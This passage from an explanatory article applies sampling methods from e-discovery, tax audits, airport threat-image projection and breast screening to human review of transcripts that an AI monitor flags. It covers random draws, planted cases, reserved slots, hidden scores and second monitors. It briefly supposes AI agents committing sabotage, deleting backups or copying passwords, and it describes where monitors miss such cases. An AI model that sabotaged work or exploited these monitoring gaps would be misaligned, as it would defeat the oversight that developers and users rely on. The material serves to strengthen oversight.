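ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* works through an example with 100,000 discarded documents. Lawyers read 383 of them and find 5 relevant ones, or 1.3%, which suggests they missed about 1,300. With 95% confidence, the true share is between 0.4% and 3%, or 400 to 3,000 documents. If they had already found 9,000 relevant documents, their recall would be between 75% and 96%.

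Often the sample contains nothing relevant. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

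By this rule, 1,600 clean draws put elusion below 0.19%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend a sample of that size and give a slightly higher limit of 0.23%, because they use a two-sided interval. Either limit can allow many misses. Grossman and Cormack give the example of asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably none of them did, but this would show only that fewer than 57,000 people in the whole country did.

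Low elusion can also make a useless search look good. If 1% of the documents are relevant and the search finds none of them, elusion is still only 1%. Grossman and Cormack therefore compare the estimated number of missed documents with the number found.

Some lawyers use a pass-or-fail version, in which a search passes only if the sample of discarded documents contains nothing relevant. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm calculates that a test strict enough to rule out recall below 70% will fail most searches unless their recall is above 94%. A single borderline document can also change the result. Dimm proposes sampling from all the documents, including those already found, and stopping early if the result is clear. In one version, the lawyers sample until they have 25 relevant documents. The search passes if it had found at least 24 of them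 and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. If the number is in between, the lawyers take a larger sample.

These tests suit lawsuits because relevant documents are fairly common in them. The pass-or-fail test needs a sample of about 12 divided by the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, the sample must include 120,000 transcripts, which would take people 46 years to read at 50 a week.

### Ten random readings a week

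In the example with a million transcripts a week, reviewers read the 50 with the highest scores and find 31 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose they have time to read ten more, drawn at random from one part of the remaining transcripts.

| Where the ten come from | Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Chance of drawing at least one bad transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places 51 to 200 | 150 | 19 | 75% |
| Places 201 to 460 | 260 | 10 | 33% |
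| Places 461 to 10,089 | 9,629 | 30 | 3% |
| All unread flags together | 10,039 | 59 | 6% |
| Transcripts the monitor did not flag | 989,911 | 10 | 0.01% |

If reviewers drew from all the unread flags, they would read 520 in a year and find about 3 bad transcripts, or one every four months. They could then say with 95% confidence that between 12 and 170 bad transcripts go unread among the flags each week. The range is wide, but the developer would at least know that the queue was leaving out a substantial number.

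Reading unflagged transcripts at random is impractical. At ten a week, reviewers would find one bad transcript about every 190 years. If they found none in a year, they could conclude only that fewer than about 5,700 of the week's unflagged transcripts were bad, when the true number is 10. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read nearly 30,000 transcripts without finding a bad one.

The table also shows the advantage of sampling by score band, in which reviewers draw some transcripts from each range of scores. Ten draws from places 51 to 200 contain 1.3 bad transcripts on average, so reviewers would quickly learn that they miss bad transcripts by stopping at place 50 and that the review budget is too small. But if the monitor scores a bad transcript as harmless, that transcript is probably somewhere among the 990,000 that it did not flag, and sampling by score band can do little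 to reveal such errors.

If reviewers have no spare time, the ten draws have to replace places 41 to 50 on the list. A developer would then miss about three bad transcripts in those places each week, but it would learn how many others it was missing.

### How a tax agency combines random and targeted audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also uses some of its audits on randomly chosen tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that it does about 15,000 of these a year, in addition to auditing returns that it suspects. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train one of the models that select suspicious returns. It does not train that model on the targeted audits, which helps it avoid the feedback loop in the policing example, where the software learned only from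 places it had already chosen.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. One method ranked returns by how much unreported tax a model predicted. Another grouped returns into bands by predicted amount and drew at random from each band, taking more from the higher ones.

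| How the method chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average error in the population estimate | Typical variation between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Random draws within bands | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Drawing returns at random within bands found nearly as much money as taking the returns with the highest predictions, and chance could explain the difference. It also gave the right estimate on average, because Henderson and colleagues knew each return's chance of selection and could weight the returns to match, counting one with a 1 in 100 chance as 100 returns.

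The weights also explain why the estimates varied so much. In the transcript example, suppose reviewers draw ten transcripts from places 461 to 10,089 and find that one is bad. It would count as about 960 bad transcripts, although that band contains only 30. A developer would need to combine many weeks of draws before trusting the total.

This was a test on old data, and every method began with two years of random audits. Unreported tax is also far more common than bad transcripts. Nearly half of the randomly chosen audits found at least $200, so a tax agency learns something from most small samples. A developer whose agents rarely misbehave would learn much less from samples of the same size.

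### Planted cases

Developers choose how many bad transcripts to plant, so they can run this test even when real ones are rare. If reviewers receive 60 planted transcripts and escalate them all, their miss rate for transcripts like these is below about 5% by the 3/n rule. A transcript planted in the agents' traffic tests the monitor, the filters and the reviewer together, while one planted directly in the review queue tests only the reviewer. Anthropic's five planted transcripts mainly tested the filters between the monitor and the reviewer.

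Airports plant test cases every day, using software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who sees a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of the planted images.

Screeners' scores on planted images seem to reflect how well they detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 secret tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did in those tests. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found such a link in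 one set of data but not in another.

A screener had to see about 100 planted images before their score was reliable enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend higher reliability for decisions about individuals, which the standard formula they use implies would take at least about 170 images, and ideally nearly 400. If each of a developer's reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and 3% of those were planted, it would take more than a year for each reviewer to see even 100 planted cases. A developer could therefore measure a whole team much sooner than it could compare individual reviewers.

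### Do planted cases make people better at finding real ones?

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted planted images, but screeners' performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check this. In Becker and colleagues' own experiments, planted letters helped students detect targets. A further experiment with 81 students tested whether they needed to be told afterwards where the target had been. Detection of the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays improved with or without this feedback, but detection of the rarely planted letter improved only among students who got it.

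Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether planting cases uses time better than having a second person read everything. In two laboratory experiments, young adults searched images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Other participants then checked any targets the first reader reported.

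Planting cases raised both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless images, and did not recommend a clinical trial. People may just have become more willing to say that they saw something. That shift could still be worthwhile for AI oversight, where missing sabotage probably does more harm than investigating a false alarm. The experiments were small, with only seven pairs of first readers in each, and no participants read real scans.

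A stronger objection is that staff learn to spot the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of the airport's planted images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a packed bag.

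Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted images, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think they would probably detect a smaller share of real threats. The 34% does not measure how many planted images screeners recognise as fake at work, because the raters knew every image contained a planted threat and could ask the software to outline it. But even a perfectly realistic planted case may help people find only others like it. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planting only Ts did not improve detection of Os. Chen and Howe describe an earlier baggage experiment in which adding a water bottle as a frequent extra target did not make people better at finding a rare gun.

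Reviewers could recognize a planted transcript if it mentions an engineer who does not exist or a project that nobody has heard of. Developers could reduce this risk by adapting real incidents and changing the details. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they added old mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work. They kept the real images and the patients' years of birth, but invented the names and record numbers. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report, which prevented follow-up for patients who did not exist. A review tool could likewise reveal that a transcript was planted when someone escalates it, before anyone investigates.

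### Reserving places for each type of risk

One type of flag can fill a list without being the most dangerous. In an earlier example, 100 authorised security tests took 44 of the 50 places, and reviewers found only 6 bad transcripts. If the developer had limited cybersecurity flags to 10 places, and all the bad transcripts were of other types, the remaining 40 places would have contained about 27 bad ones.

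Reserving places can also make reviewers miss bad transcripts. If a developer gave ten places to each of five types of risk, and all the bad transcripts belonged to one type, reviewers would find at most 10 of them instead of 31. Reserving a few places for each type and filling the rest by score might be a sensible compromise.

The IRS does something similar in its random audits, dividing taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim and drawing returns from every class. Henderson and colleagues' experiment also shows how a ranking can come to favour one type of case. One of their methods favoured returns where the model's prediction was uncertain. It chose more high-income people than the plain ranking did but found no more money, probably because the model's errors were largest for those people.

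The case for reserved places in transcript review rests on calculations and comparisons like these, which cannot show how many places each type should have. A developer also cannot reserve places for risks it hasn't thought of, which may include something like the accidental deletions that Anthropic's filter dropped. A few places for flags that fit no category would help, but only if the filter did not remove those flags first.

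To find neglected types, Grossman and Cormack also recommend searching the documents that the software discarded for specific things it might have missed. They recommend this because most of the relevant documents in a lawsuit resemble one another, but a few unusual ones may matter more than all the rest. A developer could similarly search its unflagged transcripts for deleted backups or copied passwords. This can find very rare cases that a random sample would miss, but somebody has to guess what to search for.

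### Hiding the score until the reviewer has judged

Grossman and Cormack also try to keep the software's results from influencing the people who check it. They mix documents the lawyers handed over, documents the lawyers read and rejected, and documents the software discarded. An expert judges them in random order, without seeing the software's score or which group each document came from. Grossman and Cormack consider this necessary no matter how well motivated the expert is.

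The evidence for hiding scores from people who review transcripts is indirect. Wrong AI ratings misled even experienced radiologists, and the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study did best when they first saw the AI model's evidence without its verdict. But a score may also help, and could be part of the reason radiologists found more cancers in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

A review tool could keep most of that benefit by asking for a verdict first, then showing the score and letting the reviewer change the verdict. If the tool recorded both verdicts, the developer could see how often reviewers changed their verdicts after seeing the score and whether the changes were right. The tool could also hide the score altogether for a random half of the cases, much as one hospital trial hid half of its flags for brain bleeds.

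Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that a transcript is usually in the queue because it scored highly, and in a sorted queue its position shows roughly how highly. Shuffling the queue would hide this ranking. In the English breast-screening trial, changing the reading order made no significant difference to the number of cancers found, so shuffling a short queue that people read in full probably does little harm. If reviewers might not finish the queue, shuffling could leave the worst transcripts unread. Adding random and planted transcripts would make a transcript's presence in the queue weaker evidence that the monitor had found something.

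### A second reader with a different selection

A second reader who works through the same 50 transcripts can catch the first reader's mistakes. If the first reader misses 30% of the bad transcripts, as the radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, they will close about 28 of the 50 as harmless, and about 9 of those will actually be bad. Closed cases are therefore far more likely to be bad than unread flags, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are bad. However, Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a rare target, a second person tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence that a second reader reduces such misses as mixed.

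Only a different selection can bring in transcripts that the first reader never received. Suppose a developer has two equally good monitors that make unrelated mistakes, and gives each one 25 of the 50 places. Each list would contain about 20 bad transcripts, with about 4 on both, so reviewers would find about 37 in total instead of 31. Averaging the two scores would find even more if the mistakes were unrelated. But averaging can also rank a bad transcript too low for review when only one monitor detects it, whereas separate lists could still include it.

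The overlap between the two selections also gives an estimate of the total number of bad transcripts. Suppose one reader finds 31 bad transcripts and another, working from a different selection, finds 25. If 8 are the same, the second reader found about a quarter of the first reader's cases, and so probably found about a quarter of all the bad transcripts. The estimated total is 31 × 25 / 8, or about 97, which is close to the true total of 100.

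Real monitors probably miss many of the same cases, especially if both are versions of the same AI model. If both mostly detect crude sabotage, the readers might have 15 cases in common instead of 8. The estimate would be only 52, and the developer would greatly underestimate how many cases it was missing. A second selection based on something other than an AI model's judgment, such as complaints from engineers or unexpected changes to files, would probably overlap less.

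A second selection of items helps only if someone has to review it. Boston's restaurant inspection pilot combined rankings that had little overlap, but inspectors skipped most of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked.

Grossman and Cormack describe a fair way to compare two methods of selecting documents. They sort the documents into four groups: those selected by both methods, only the first, only the second, and neither. An expert then judges 600 from each group without knowing which group they came from. For transcripts, the two groups that only one monitor selected would be the most informative, because they show what each monitor adds. The group that neither selected would still be nearly all harmless, and finding no bad transcripts among 600 would show only that fewer than about 1 in 200 in that group were bad.
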